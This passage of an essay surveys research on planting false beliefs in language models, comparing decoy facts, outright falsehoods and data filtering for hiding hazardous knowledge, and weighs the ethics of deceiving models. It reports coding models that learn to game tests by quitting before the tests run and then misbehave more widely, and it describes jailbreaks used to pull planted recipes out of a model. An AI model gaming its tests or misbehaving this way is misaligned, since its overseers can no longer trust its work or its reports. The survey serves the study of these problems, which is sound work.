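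The belief was weaker when challenged. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, said that reliable sources disagreed, and then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model kept to its claim more often than the original model but less often than a model with ordinary SDF. Further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt narrowed that gap but did not close it.

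Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including real places, Hogwarts, and an "Ondari River" that doesn't exist. Models trained with ordinary SDF lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, even though each had learned only one false claim. The model that took its claims from the prompt kept most of this ability.

### What happens when training continues?

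Developers often keep training a model after giving it a belief, so it matters whether the belief still has its intended effect after the further training. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* with a belief about cheating.

Developers train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for instance by making the program quit before the tests run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as helping malicious users. It had also found that if the prompt during this training describes cheating as acceptable, the model still learns to cheat but doesn't start misbehaving in other ways.

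Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by having the model read documents beforehand. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents containing ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used for a claim. The documents presented cheating as a way to help developers find and fix weak tests. The model then seemed to hold this view, expressing it in related tasks, defending it in debate, and judging its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

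Then they rewarded the model on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat, and its misbehaviour spread more than in models that had never read the documents. The researchers averaged ten scores, including one for whether the model would frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, with higher scores meaning worse behaviour. The five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Models whose training prompt had called cheating acceptable scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat.

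Documents did steer later training when they didn't have to undo anything the model had already learned. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents in which models that cheat also judge moral questions by their consequences. Nothing in the original model connected the two. After a model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it gave many more answers that appealed to consequences. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

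Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but has trouble overriding an old one, and that a model can pass every behavioural test of belief while the old association still influences it. Their evidence comes from one model and one set of coding problems. They also suggest that their documents may instead have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour. That wouldn't be surprising, since one document opens with a famous case of an AI gaming its score and describes it as a warning. A view about whether cheating is acceptable may also behave differently from a factual belief, such as one about an oven.

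Even so, the result is a reason for caution about denying that K can exist. A model could repeat the denial and defend it in debate while its knowledge of chemistry stayed intact, and later training in chemistry might bring that knowledge back into use. A wrong third step is closer to a new association, provided the model never read the correct step. Nobody has tested either case, as the mathematics training that Wang and colleagues tried was unrelated to the planted claims.

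### Is it belief or role-play?

All of these results rely on some way of deciding what a model believes, and researchers disagree about how good the tests are.

The same model can pass one test of belief and fail another. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which partly replicates the Anthropic study, argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. The author considers measurement the core problem in this research. By the definition used here, Haiku doesn't believe in inverse-cube gravity, because it isn't consistent about it, but a student who relied on it for physics homework would still get wrong answers.

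The claim about ignored code, which Wang and colleagues planted in a model, is an even clearer case. When instructed to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, the model sometimes put an "ignore" comment in front of the code, as though it expected reviewers to stop reading there. Yet when it compared the two versions of the claim, it almost always identified the planted one as false. Stating the claim in the prompt instead of planting it had the same effect on the model's code, so the model may only have been going along with what it had been told.

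Role-play is hard to rule out because it can produce the same answers as belief. Sutradhar and Roger's original model often went along with a claim in its prompt, but nearly always said where the claim came from. Their extra training penalised any such mention, even in the model's written reasoning. They acknowledge that this might have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed.

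They therefore also looked at the model's activations, using a tool that translates them into the words they point towards. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" kept appearing. In the trained model, these words were about as rare as when it recalled something true. This is better evidence than the answers alone, because the training rewarded the model for its text, not its activations. But the model has 8 billion parameters, and Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because they know more and may be better at noticing conflicts in what they know.

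Evidence from inside the model can also make belief look like disbelief, because a probe may separate planted claims from real knowledge for some other reason. Slocum and colleagues noticed that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and they think their strict probes may have picked up on that. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. A planted claim may therefore stand out because of how the model learned it, even if the model relies on it like any other fact.

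That still matters to a developer with something to hide, because a model might learn to use the same traces. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers train the model itself to tell planted claims from true ones and see whether it still can't. Suppose a developer had planted 100 decoys and someone trained the model to recognise 50 of them. If it could then pick out the other 50, all 100 would be secure only while the list of the first 50 stayed secret. The strict probes could already separate subtle technical falsehoods from real knowledge, so a model might well learn to spot a wrong step in a recipe.

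## Do false documents keep knowledge from a model better than filtering?

Teaching a model a false recipe for compound K is hard to excuse if leaving the real one out of its training data would keep the secret just as well. So the moral comparison depends partly on whether false documents work better than filtering.

False documents might work better than filtering because a filter misses some passages, and a consistent false account could outweigh them. Anyone who retrained the model would also have to overcome a false belief, not just fill a gap. O'Brien and colleagues expected false documents to strengthen the protection that filtering gave their models, and they tested this directly in *Deep Ignorance*.

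### Two false versions of the same papers

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rewrite their stand-in papers on dangerous biology in two ways. For the "weak" version, they told it to replace figures, technical terms and names with wrong ones that a non-expert would believe, and to leave common knowledge alone. Their sample passage describes the anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped, with small, orange, square colonies. This version is close to a decoy, although the instructions also encouraged made-up words, which a careful reader might look up.

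For the "strong" version, Claude kept the subject of each paragraph but replaced the facts with school-level vocabulary about the parts of a cell. The instructions asked for a "somewhat nonsensical" result, and the sample calls the same bacterium a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". This contradicts the textbooks as openly as an outright falsehood does. A model could believe that "K cannot exist", but it's hard to say what anyone would believe after reading about a mitochondrial virus.

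O'Brien and colleagues added false papers to the annealing phase of models trained on filtered data. The experiment compares filtering alone with filtering plus false documents, so it doesn't show how well false documents would work if the true papers were still in the corpus.

The false papers helped on one measure, slightly slowing the models' improvement on multiple-choice questions when the researchers retrained the models on real papers. Against every other attack, the false papers made no difference or weakened the protection. They often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the knowledge the researchers wanted to suppress.

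Filtering alone had already brought the models down to about chance on the test that scored each answer option separately, so adding false documents could hardly lower their scores further.

A second attempt also failed. Claude rewrote answers to harmful requests so that the instructions looked plausible but wouldn't work, and the researchers trained small models with 1.7 billion parameters on the rewritten answers. This did little to protect the models against attacks, while circuit breaking worked. But the researchers graded the models on 250 new requests, so they were testing whether a model picks up a general habit of giving bad instructions, which a decoy for one particular recipe doesn't need.

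### Why did false papers raise the scores?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers raised scores by making the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess from clues in the answer options. If so, the scores rose without any gain in real knowledge. Some truth may also have survived the rewriting. The sample weak passage still correctly attributes anthrax to a bacterium, and Claude probably left other true statements in place across thousands of papers.

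The researchers also suspect that the errors didn't form a consistent false account. Claude rewrote each passage separately, so the colonies might be orange in one paper and striped in another.

Later work on other facts supports this suspicion. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, trained models on false biographies of real public figures. If one passage gives Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another gives it as Tokyo, training pulls the parameters in different directions. The researchers measured this by comparing the gradients of two passages, meaning the directions in which each would move the parameters:

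$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 \rVert \, \lVert g_2 \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the passages pull in the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. Fewer than 10 per cent of pairs of true passages conflicted, compared with nearly half of the pairs of false ones.

Ye and colleagues then wrote a single false profile for each person, generated 500 passages from it, and discarded any that departed from the profile, which eliminated nearly all conflicts. After training on these passages, a model answered 38 per cent of questions about the targets correctly, compared with 49 per cent after training on the inconsistent ones. When only 90 per cent of the passages were consistent, accuracy was 51 per cent, so a small share of contradictions cancelled the benefit.

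Consistency is fairly easy to check for birthplaces but much harder to check in a field such as virology, where changing one fact affects many others. Even in a biography, changing a man's father and grandfather independently may create an impossible family.

### Where false documents succeeded

Wang and colleagues reported a much better result in April 2025. They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on false documents about making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a petrol bomb, and breaking into a laboratory that handles the most dangerous germs. The model still refused direct requests, so they used a jailbreak containing 400 examples. Once the model complied, it almost always gave the false version.

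They also tried an automated search for text that gets around refusals. The model again gave only false information, but the search failed to jailbreak the original Haiku. On a standard test of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Planting falsehoods about four dangerous subjects may therefore have made it slightly easier to get true answers about others.

The experiments by O'Brien and Wang differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

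| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished commercial model |
| **True knowledge beforehand** | Mostly absent, because of the filter | Present |
| **Subject** | A whole research field | Four narrow topics |
| **False documents** | Each paper rewritten separately | About 40,000 documents written from a shared description |
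| **Stage of training** | Annealing, among 50 billion tokens of other text | Separate fine-tuning |
| **Main measure** | How often the model gives the right answer | Which version a jailbroken model gives |

The last row explains much of the disagreement between the results. A model could firmly believe that anthrax colonies are square and still guess correctly on a test where "square" isn't an option. O'Brien and colleagues would have counted that as a failure to suppress knowledge, while Wang and colleagues would have counted the belief as a success. They also compared their model with the original Haiku, not with a filtered one, so their result doesn't show that false documents work better than filtering.

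It also doesn't show that a false recipe would waste an attacker's time. In one sample, the model fluently gave a recipe for a petrol bomb that calls for orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves, which would fool few people. A wrong step in an obscure chemical process would be harder to spot. Wang and colleagues ask whether malicious users could check the model's answers against other sources.

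### Does the truth survive underneath?

Haiku had learned the real information before it was trained on the false documents. That training might have removed the information, or Haiku might just have stopped including it in its answers.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the right answer, *θ* the model's parameters after training, and *U* the process that is supposed to remove the fact. The fact is gone only if

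$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. Under this condition, the final parameters would look the same whichever year was correct, apart from random variation in training.

Nobody can directly calculate how much knowledge remains in a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for it by retraining. They choose facts that are independent of one another, try to remove them all, then retrain the model on the right answers to some and test it on the rest. For example, learning the date of one battle doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model improves on battles it wasn't retrained on, it must still have had those dates.

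They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, retraining it on 628 questions and testing it on another 157. One of their removal methods used falsehoods. For each multiple-choice question, they trained the model on a separate text asserting each of the wrong answers. To see how much came back, they calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the altered model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

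For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. If the original model would get 80 per cent of the held-out questions right, an altered model with a recovery rate of 88 per cent would get about 70 per cent. A model that had lost the facts would get 25 per cent by guessing among four options, a recovery rate of about 31 per cent. Training on wrong answers also lowered accuracy less than the other methods did before any retraining.

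*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that these methods add a single mechanism that suppresses all the unwanted facts in certain contexts. Retraining on a few of the facts would remove the mechanism and so bring back the rest.

This method is a weak version of what Wang and colleagues did. A model that reads three incompatible dates for one battle has little reason to believe any of them, and the true date is the only option the false texts leave out. Fabien Roger worked on both studies, and his essay about the 2024 paper, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still lists false facts among the promising approaches. He argues that being unable to tell which facts are fake is almost as bad for a model as knowing none of them. He also sees an advantage over ignorance, because if 90 per cent of the software vulnerabilities a hostile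 AI knew about were fake, trying to use one would probably get it caught.

False documents only keep knowledge from a model if it can't tell the false claims from the true ones. Slocum and colleagues could separate most planted claims from real knowledge with their strict probes, so the model may contain enough information to do the same. Wang and colleagues left a test that includes fine-tuning to future work, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would have brought back Haiku's real knowledge.

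A false answer can also give away the true one. In a discussion below the essay, Roger considers a model whose facts about Harry Potter have all been replaced by their opposites. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing the model's answers. The decoy for K has this weakness. Someone who sees "heat rapidly" and knows that the developer plants opposites can infer "cool slowly". In Deeb and Roger's terms, the parameters would still carry information about the truth, even if the model had never read it. A decoy chosen at random from many plausible steps would reveal much less, and a filter that removed every mention of the step would reveal nothing.

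### What happens to the model's other knowledge?

Filtering barely changed O'Brien's models outside biology. Replacing facts in a trained model can do far more damage. Ye and colleagues compared several ways of making Llama 3 8B forget facts about public figures, and calculated how much other knowledge each one cost:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{accuracy lost on other facts}}{\text{accuracy lost on the target facts}}$$

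The last column of the table shows how often the model avoided hallucinating (making up information) in a separate test on unrelated subjects. The original model scored 71 per cent.

| Method | Accuracy lost on target facts (points) | Accuracy lost on other facts (points) | Cost | Hallucination test (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Make the true text less probable** | 46 | 13 | 0.28 | 66 |
| **Train the model to refuse** | 41 | 18 | 0.44 | 85 |
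| **Train it on false passages** | 30 | 39 | 1.30 | 38 |
| **Train it to prefer alternative answers** | 64 | 39 | 0.61 | 45 |

The false passages destroyed more of the model's other knowledge than of the knowledge they targeted. Ye and colleagues think repeated training on false answers also taught the model to make things up in general. The high score for refusal may be misleading, because a model that declines more questions has fewer chances to make something up.

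Consistent documents reduce the damage but don't remove it. Applying the same formula to the biography experiment gives damage of about 0.65 for consistent biographies and 0.80 for inconsistent ones. Both are at least twice the damage from making the true text less probable.

Wang and colleagues saw hardly any change in Haiku's general abilities, and its score on college chemistry didn't fall after it learned false recipes for ricin and methamphetamine. So false documents don't always damage a model. But general tests may miss some damage, such as the trouble Sutradhar and Roger's SDF models had telling real things from fictional ones.

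The method in the bottom row of the table, from *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024), trains a model on several plausible alternatives to each true answer rather than on one falsehood. This makes the model less confident in its answers about the subject, which is closer to uncertainty than to a false belief. Five alternatives worked better than ten, scoring 0.74 against 0.25 on a test of how closely the model resembled one that had never learned the facts. Both scores passed the test's threshold of 0.05. However, the facts concerned invented authors, and the model had learned them in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that tests on facts learned this way make removal look more durable than it is for facts learned in pretraining.

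### When it is too late to filter

For a model that a developer hasn't trained yet, the evidence favours filtering. The only direct comparison found no convincing benefit from adding false documents. A developer that wants more protection can add the suppression steps that Glarou and Jaggi combined with filtering. These made retraining much harder for an attacker, at least in small models, whereas the false biology papers barely slowed it down. Suppression needs no false text, because it uses the most clearly medical quarter of the text that the filter removed.

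Filtering might still not be enough with a large model that can guess the missing facts. Roger points out that the developer also has to get the filter right the first time, because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide to large ones.

Once a model has learned the recipe for K, filtering requires retraining it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for all their pretraining runs came to $476,000, and their models were far smaller than today's best. Generating a set of false documents about one claim costs about $80. A company that discovers a dangerous capability a week before release can't realistically retrain its model, so it has a stronger case for false documents than a company that is still choosing its training data.

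The strength of the case for false documents depends on what an attacker can do. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can retrain it, and whatever true knowledge survives may come back. If the company keeps the parameters on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model, attackers have to rely on prompts. Haiku kept giving false answers under both jailbreaks that Wang and colleagues tried. A model that can search the web might still find the real recipe.

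Even then, the company could try to make the model uncertain instead of wrong. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to give every option in a multiple-choice question the same probability. The model then refused to answer more than 90 per cent of open questions about the people it was supposed to forget. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes two replacements for a fact that aren't false, the word "dummy" and an answer that acknowledges the topic without revealing the fact. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) recommends that a model express uncertainty rather than give an invented substitute, because this misleads users less.

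These methods may also leave the truth in the model's parameters, so they aren't clearly safer against someone who can retrain it. But a company worried only about prompts would have to show that these methods had failed before it could call a false recipe necessary. It would have to show this again for its next model, whose training data it could still filter.

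## Is a plausible decoy morally different from an outright falsehood?

Suppose a company can't make its trained model forget how to prepare compound K, so it decides to teach the model something false. It could write training documents that falsely give the third step as rapid heating, or documents that say K cannot exist. Philosophers' arguments about lying mostly concern what one person says to another, but a developer that trains a model on false documents may never say anything to it. It therefore helps to work out what kind of act this is before comparing the two falsehoods.

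### Telling, forging and altering

The developer could tell the model directly by writing "We confirm that step three is rapid heating" in the system prompt, the instructions it places before every conversation. It could fabricate a chemistry textbook with an invented author and add it to the corpus. Or it could take a real textbook and change only "cool slowly" to "heat rapidly".

The direct statement has every feature of a lie, except that a model may not be the kind of listener one can lie to. The traditional definition requires the speaker to believe that the listener is a person, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that people can lie to an animal or a robot. Whether or not the statement counts as a lie, the developer has vouched for something it believes to be false. On the view that lying is a matter of commitment, this vouching is what distinguishes a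 lie from other deceptions.

In the fabricated textbook, the assurance comes from an author who doesn't exist, but that doesn't obviously clear the developer of responsibility. *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence* (Mahon, 2003) quotes the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that anyone who writes a book that purports to be history implicitly undertakes not to lie in it. Adding a text to a corpus doesn't amount to vouching for it, since a corpus also contains novels and satire, but the developer wrote this textbook so that the model would take it as fact.

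The altered textbook attributes false statements to a real author. Suppose Ben orders a survey of a building he wants to buy, and Anna intercepts it and changes "failed" to "passed" in the paragraph on the roof. She hasn't told him anything, but hardly anyone would think better of her for that, since Ben did what a careful buyer should do and she used his precaution to deceive him. The accurate paragraphs on the plumbing make the altered one more convincing, just as the accurate chapters of a chemistry textbook would make its altered passages more convincing.

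### Kant's suitcase

Immanuel Kant, whose published writings forbid all lying, allowed some deception without assertion. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, he imagines wanting people to think he is leaving on a journey, so he packs his luggage and lets them draw the conclusion. He also mentions the financier John Law, who went on building so that nobody would guess he meant to abscond. On this account, the packer hasn't lied, because a person lies only after giving others to understand that he will tell them what he thinks. Nobody had a right to such a declaration from him. (Mahon cautions that Kant based these lectures on another philosopher's textbooks, so they may not give his own position.)

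Planting evidence can be entirely innocent. In *Lying, Deception and Kant*, Alexander Pruss describes a victim who lays a false trail at a crossroads while fleeing a murderer. Pruss thinks there is a morally significant difference between lying and deceiving, and that Kant's ethics can't account for it. A developer might say that it, too, has only laid a false trail, because it never promised to tell the model its thoughts and only left some documents where the model would find them.

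The fabricated textbook is not a close match for the suitcase. The suitcase really is packed, and the onlookers go wrong only in what they infer from it. The textbook states the falsehood outright, so the model needs only to accept what it reads. A closer match would be a set of true documents chosen to suggest a false conclusion, such as genuine invoices for furnaces that imply K's makers use great heat. The filter that removed unfavourable medical reports also works this way.

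The same lectures contain an argument against the developer. Kant says that a man who spreads false news offends against mankind even if he wrongs nobody in particular. Apart from speculation, people can learn only from experience, which is limited, or from what others tell them, so if everyone spread false news, the desire for knowledge would be frustrated. A language model in pretraining depends on what others tell it for nearly everything. It cannot look at luggage or walk down a street to observe things for itself, and planted evidence reaches it in the same form as testimony.

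This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can wrong a model. The people who later ask the model about K also depend on what others tell them, and the textbook's falsehoods reach them through the model's answers.

### Is a decoy milder?

A developer can use any of these forms for either falsehood. It could tell the model directly that K cannot exist, or insert the wrong step into a forged book. Any moral difference between the decoy and the denial must therefore come from the effects of the two claims.

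The usual argument for the decoy is that it is narrow. A model that is wrong about step three can still know that K exists, what it does to the body and how to treat K poisoning, while a model that denies K's existence will get all of that wrong. To keep the documents consistent with that denial, the developer also has to invent explanations for every reported poisoning.

How much a decoy harms innocent users depends heavily on which step the developer changes. The nurse wants to know whether K could have formed in a warehouse. If the warehouse cooled slowly overnight, a model that believes in rapid heating may tell her not to worry. If the developer had instead changed the name of a rare catalyst that nobody would have in a warehouse, the decoy could spoil the recipe for a poisoner without affecting the answer to her question. So a decoy can be much milder than a denial, but only if the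 developer looks for a detail that matters to hardly anyone except the people it wants to stop.

A decoy guards a dangerous truth, as its defenders also say, but so do the denial and filtering. The point seems to favour decoys because the outright falsehoods in the experiments, such as inverse-cube gravity, protect nobody. When the decoy and the denial are both about K, the danger of the recipe can help to justify either, but it doesn't make one better than the other.

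Kant's excuse for lying to a thief doesn't obviously extend to a developer who gives a model a false recipe for K. Kant says that if an enemy takes him by the throat and asks where he keeps his money, he may answer falsely, because the thief will misuse the truth and knows that he has no right to it. Someone who asks a model how to make K in order to poison a neighbour is in much the same position as the thief. But the developer deceives the poisoner only by deceiving the model, which has threatened nobody and which will give the same false recipe to a toxicologist.

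### Is a decoy worse?

The case against the decoy starts with the fact that it is designed to escape notice. Kant thought that trying to poison a man was viler than attacking him on the highway, because he can defend himself against the attacker but has to eat. A model likewise has to learn from whatever text its developer provides. If that text flatly denies that K can exist, the model may have grounds for doubt in what else it knows about chemistry, but a wrong step that fits that knowledge gives it none. Models also take up plausible falsehoods more readily than implausible ones.

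I doubt that this makes the denial more honest. A developer that writes thousands of documents stating that K cannot exist wants the model to believe them. If the model sees through the claim, the plan has failed, but the developer still tried to deceive it. It would be different if the developer had deliberately given careful readers a way to detect the falsehood, for instance by citing a journal that any chemist would know doesn't exist.

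Still, being able to discover a deception benefits the deceived, whatever the deceiver intended. The decoy usually causes fewer false beliefs, and the denial is usually easier to discover. For most purposes I'd put more weight on the number of false beliefs, because a firm mistake about one catalyst does much less harm than a shaky one about whether a poison exists. The decoy and the denial differ in how much damage the developer does, but they belong to the same moral category, since in both cases the developer creates a false belief on purpose and needs the model not to notice.

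### The virology class

In 2025, Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, and Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the Anthropic study by Wang and colleagues, debated planting false beliefs in models. Kulveit thought it was broadly a bad idea. He expected it to set up adversarial dynamics between models and people, make models more paranoid and distressed, and produce brittle beliefs. He compared the models to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it on the right occasions, perhaps without believing it.

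Marks agreed about the adversarial dynamics and the distress, but thought these worries applied only to widely deployed models, not to research models. He wasn't persuaded by the Soviet comparison, because the developers had trained a model on text that looked like web pages, and the chatbot had then come to assert the claims too, without being drilled to recite them. He considered it an open empirical question how stable such beliefs are.

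Marks also thought that developers could remove most of the hazard by telling the model that they had used the technique, even without listing the false beliefs. He gave the example of a college virology class in which the professor announces on the first day that some of the course material is false. Students who try to use the material to make bioweapons would then be more likely to fail or to set off monitoring systems. Marks expected most people to feel that this didn't particularly violate the students and wouldn't much reduce their trust in the professor on other matters.

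I think he is right about the professor, but the students have several protections that a model lacks. They hear the warning before the first lesson, so they can be slightly skeptical of everything that follows, whereas a developer may warn a model only after it has formed the belief. The students can also look things up in a library or drop the course.

That last protection matters in the jurist Hugo Grotius's account of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it. Grotius thought that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, and that nobody can lie to a person who has consented to hear untruths. Students who stay after the announcement have arguably consented, but a model that receives the same announcement has only been notified. Grotius also thought that someone with an absolute right over all of another person's rights could speak falsely to that person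 without lying, which would excuse developers completely if they had such a right over their models. Critics find definitions of this kind too lax, because deceptions that people would otherwise condemn no longer count as lies.

### Research models and deployed models

Kulveit questioned whether anyone could keep research and deployment separate. Researchers who study how a model might misbehave want its situation to look as much like real use as possible. If a developer discloses planted beliefs to deployed models but not to research models, a model may infer which kind it is from whether it received a disclosure, which would spoil the experiment. If it can't, a deployed model can't be sure that it isn't in an experiment, and its distrust may carry over into deployment. Kulveit noted that in some earlier experiments, Anthropic's model Claude had already suspected in its written reasoning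 that the company was lying to it.

Marks replied with two reasons for treating the models differently. First, if false beliefs go against a model's preferences, giving them to many running copies is worse than giving them to a few. Second, a developer may someday need to tell a model something true and be believed, for instance when offering it a deal. He thought researchers had already lost the trust of models in the laboratory by routinely inventing stories, such as needing the answer to a maths problem to carry out a bank robbery. Models that believe they are acting in the real world might still trust researchers.

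He then conceded much of Kulveit's point. He was unsure that deployed models would still be trusting if they suspected they were in a test, and he thought it generally risky to promise never to lie to one group while lying freely to a neighbouring group when the boundary between them is fuzzy.

Kulveit said that there are reasons of duty not to lie and that honesty is a virtue. The model's preferences weren't the main issue for him, and he broadly tries not to lie even to people who prefer to hear lies. This changes which differences between research and deployment matter. If lying is wrong because it frustrates preferences, a researcher has little to worry about with a model that has no preferences or runs only a few times. But the number of copies doesn't matter much if lying is wrong because of how it affects the researcher's character.

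The appeal to duty is harder to apply than it sounds, though. Novelists, actors and poker players say false things without being dishonest, because everyone concerned knows what they are doing. A researcher who plants the false cake recipe in a model that nobody will use has misled at most the model. Kulveit needs some reason to think that researchers owe the model honesty, or that deceiving models will make them more likely to deceive people. He did say he'd feel differently about work presented as testing a model's robustness to false information.

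### Is fine-tuning more like instruction than web text is?

Kulveit argued that it matters how a falsehood reaches the model. Pretraining text is full of lies, spam and propaganda, and users type in more. Nobody can prevent this, so he found it more acceptable to live with those lies and train models to withstand them. But developers curate the fine-tuning data, which, along with the system prompt, is the closest thing in current training to direct instruction. In his view, using it to plant a falsehood violates an implicit contract. This argument also makes the virology professor's announcement less reassuring, because a model told that its developer sometimes lies during its core instruction could come to distrust everything.

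Kulveit marked this passage as mostly written by AI models expanding on his thoughts. He read it as a sign that current AI characters broadly want a trusted channel to their developers. The passage is weak evidence about what models want, since he had drawn them into the argument, but its reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Among other questions, Marks asked whether Kulveit would object as strongly if the developer mixed the same documents into pretraining. I don't see why the objection should be much weaker. Pretraining is a less trusted place for the documents, but in either phase they differ from ordinary spam because the developer wrote them to mislead the model.

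The format of the text doesn't settle the question either. Developers also use invented documents to teach models things they sincerely want them to learn. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports surprisingly good results from training on model-written documents, resembling generic pretraining text, about Claude's constitution, the company's account of the values it wants the model to have. A company that also uses such documents for decoys is planting falsehoods in the same kind of text it uses to teach the model values. This strengthens Kulveit's case, though it means drawing the line more by the developer's purpose than by the phase of training.

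Marks also asked whether Kulveit objected to editing a model's parameters or activations so that it recalls a wrong fact. That looks more like producing a false belief by operating on someone's brain, which isn't deception on Mahon's definition. It would be strange if a developer could improve its conduct by switching from documents to direct edits. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden avoids this result by proposing that developers induce a false belief by other means only where they could permissibly have made the corresponding false statement.

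### Does a general warning end the deception?

Finnveden wants developers to be scrupulously honest in certain situations, especially when offering a model a deal, but he allows for falsehoods elsewhere. He discusses false information about weapons and about a model's own situation and safety measures, as well as staged tests of its behavior. A developer could tell the model that some of what it has seen on these subjects is false "without saying which parts". The model would then be uncertain, and Finnveden would no longer call the practice deception. He thinks this uncertainty would preserve most of the benefit, largely because the most capable and dangerous models could probably guess what their developers were doing anyway.

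This is right if the warning really makes the model uncertain. Deceiving someone requires a false belief, and a model that gives "heat rapidly" even odds has no firm belief about step three. How uncertain a reader should become depends on how many statements the warning covers. If a share *f* of them is false and the reader can't tell which, each statement deserves a confidence of

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = 1 - f$$

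Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements about poisons and 100 of them are decoys. After a warning about the whole subject, a careful reader should still be 99 per cent confident in each decoy, so the warning creates very little doubt. If the warning covers only the 150 statements about how to prepare the most dangerous poisons, and all 100 decoys are among them, confidence in each decoy should drop to a third. A narrower warning is more honest with the model, but it also gives a poisoner a better idea of which answers to distrust.

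A real model may not respond to the warning. Marks himself noted that the models in his team's study kept giving the planted answers after such a warning and couldn't say which of their beliefs were synthetic. This is a problem for the virology class example, because a student who heard the professor's announcement but still defended every false lesson with complete confidence would be deceived. If a developer knows from its own tests that the warning has no effect, it can't claim that the warning turned the belief into doubt.

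The developer could train the model to apply the warning and say, when asked about K, that its information may be deliberately wrong. That would end the deception, but the poisoner would also learn not to rely on the recipe, so the decoy would achieve little more than a gap in the model's knowledge would.

A warning that doesn't change the model's belief can still matter morally, because the developer has been somewhat more open and has given the model a reason to defer when someone presents better evidence. For offers of a deal, Finnveden suggests a different kind of notice, in which the developer promises to keep these particular commitments without guaranteeing that everything in the training data is accurate. This tells the model what it can rely on, which may be more useful to it than a vague statement that something is false.

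Finnveden goes further and thinks such deception can be morally acceptable even without a warning, if the company tries to do right by its models by offering them compensation and negotiating honestly. He thinks it should also tell some copies of the model about the deception and let them object, though he admits that a copy with a different prompt may not represent the others. He reasons that the company needs a way to check whether the models are keeping their side of the bargain. That is a good reason for a staged test, but it doesn't really apply to the recipe for K, which the developer falsifies because it distrusts the people who might ask for it.

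### Does the purpose survive disclosure?

A developer can test any method of controlling what a model knows by asking whether the method would still serve its purpose if the model knew about it. The answer depends on how much the developer discloses.

| | If the developer gives a general notice | If the developer gives the details |
|---|---|---|
| **Filtering** | "We left out material on certain poisons." The recipe stays secret. | "We left out the preparation of K." The recipe still stays secret, although the model learns that K exists. |
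| **Decoy** | "Some of the recipes for poisons are wrong." The true step stays secret, but the false one fools fewer people. | "Step three is not rapid heating." The decoy stops working, and may point to the true step. |
| **Specific falsehood** | "Some of what you have read is false." The denial survives because the notice is so vague. | "K can exist, although we taught you otherwise." Nothing remains of the denial. |

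The decoy does better than the denial because there are many ways to get a step wrong. Someone who learns that a recipe contains an error still has to find the error and correct it, whereas someone who learns that "K cannot exist" is false knows at once that K can exist. A developer could give a slightly more informative notice, such as "We have denied the existence of some real compounds", but the model would have reason to doubt the denial whenever K came up.

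The test therefore doesn't divide falsehoods by plausibility. An absurd boiling point for K could still work after a notice that some figures are wrong, because it has countless alternatives. A plausible answer to a yes-or-no question could not. A decoy that reverses the truth fails as easily as the denial.

Filtering sometimes fails the test, as when a government hides a massacre or a developer leaves out text about monitoring so that its model will think it is unobserved. The test works well for identifying methods that depend on a false belief, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether a fabricated textbook is an assertion.

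The test can't show that depending on a false belief is wrong. A surprise party fails it, and so does a staged opportunity to misbehave if the developer has to announce which opportunity is staged. Passing the test doesn't make a method acceptable either, since openly announced censorship passes.

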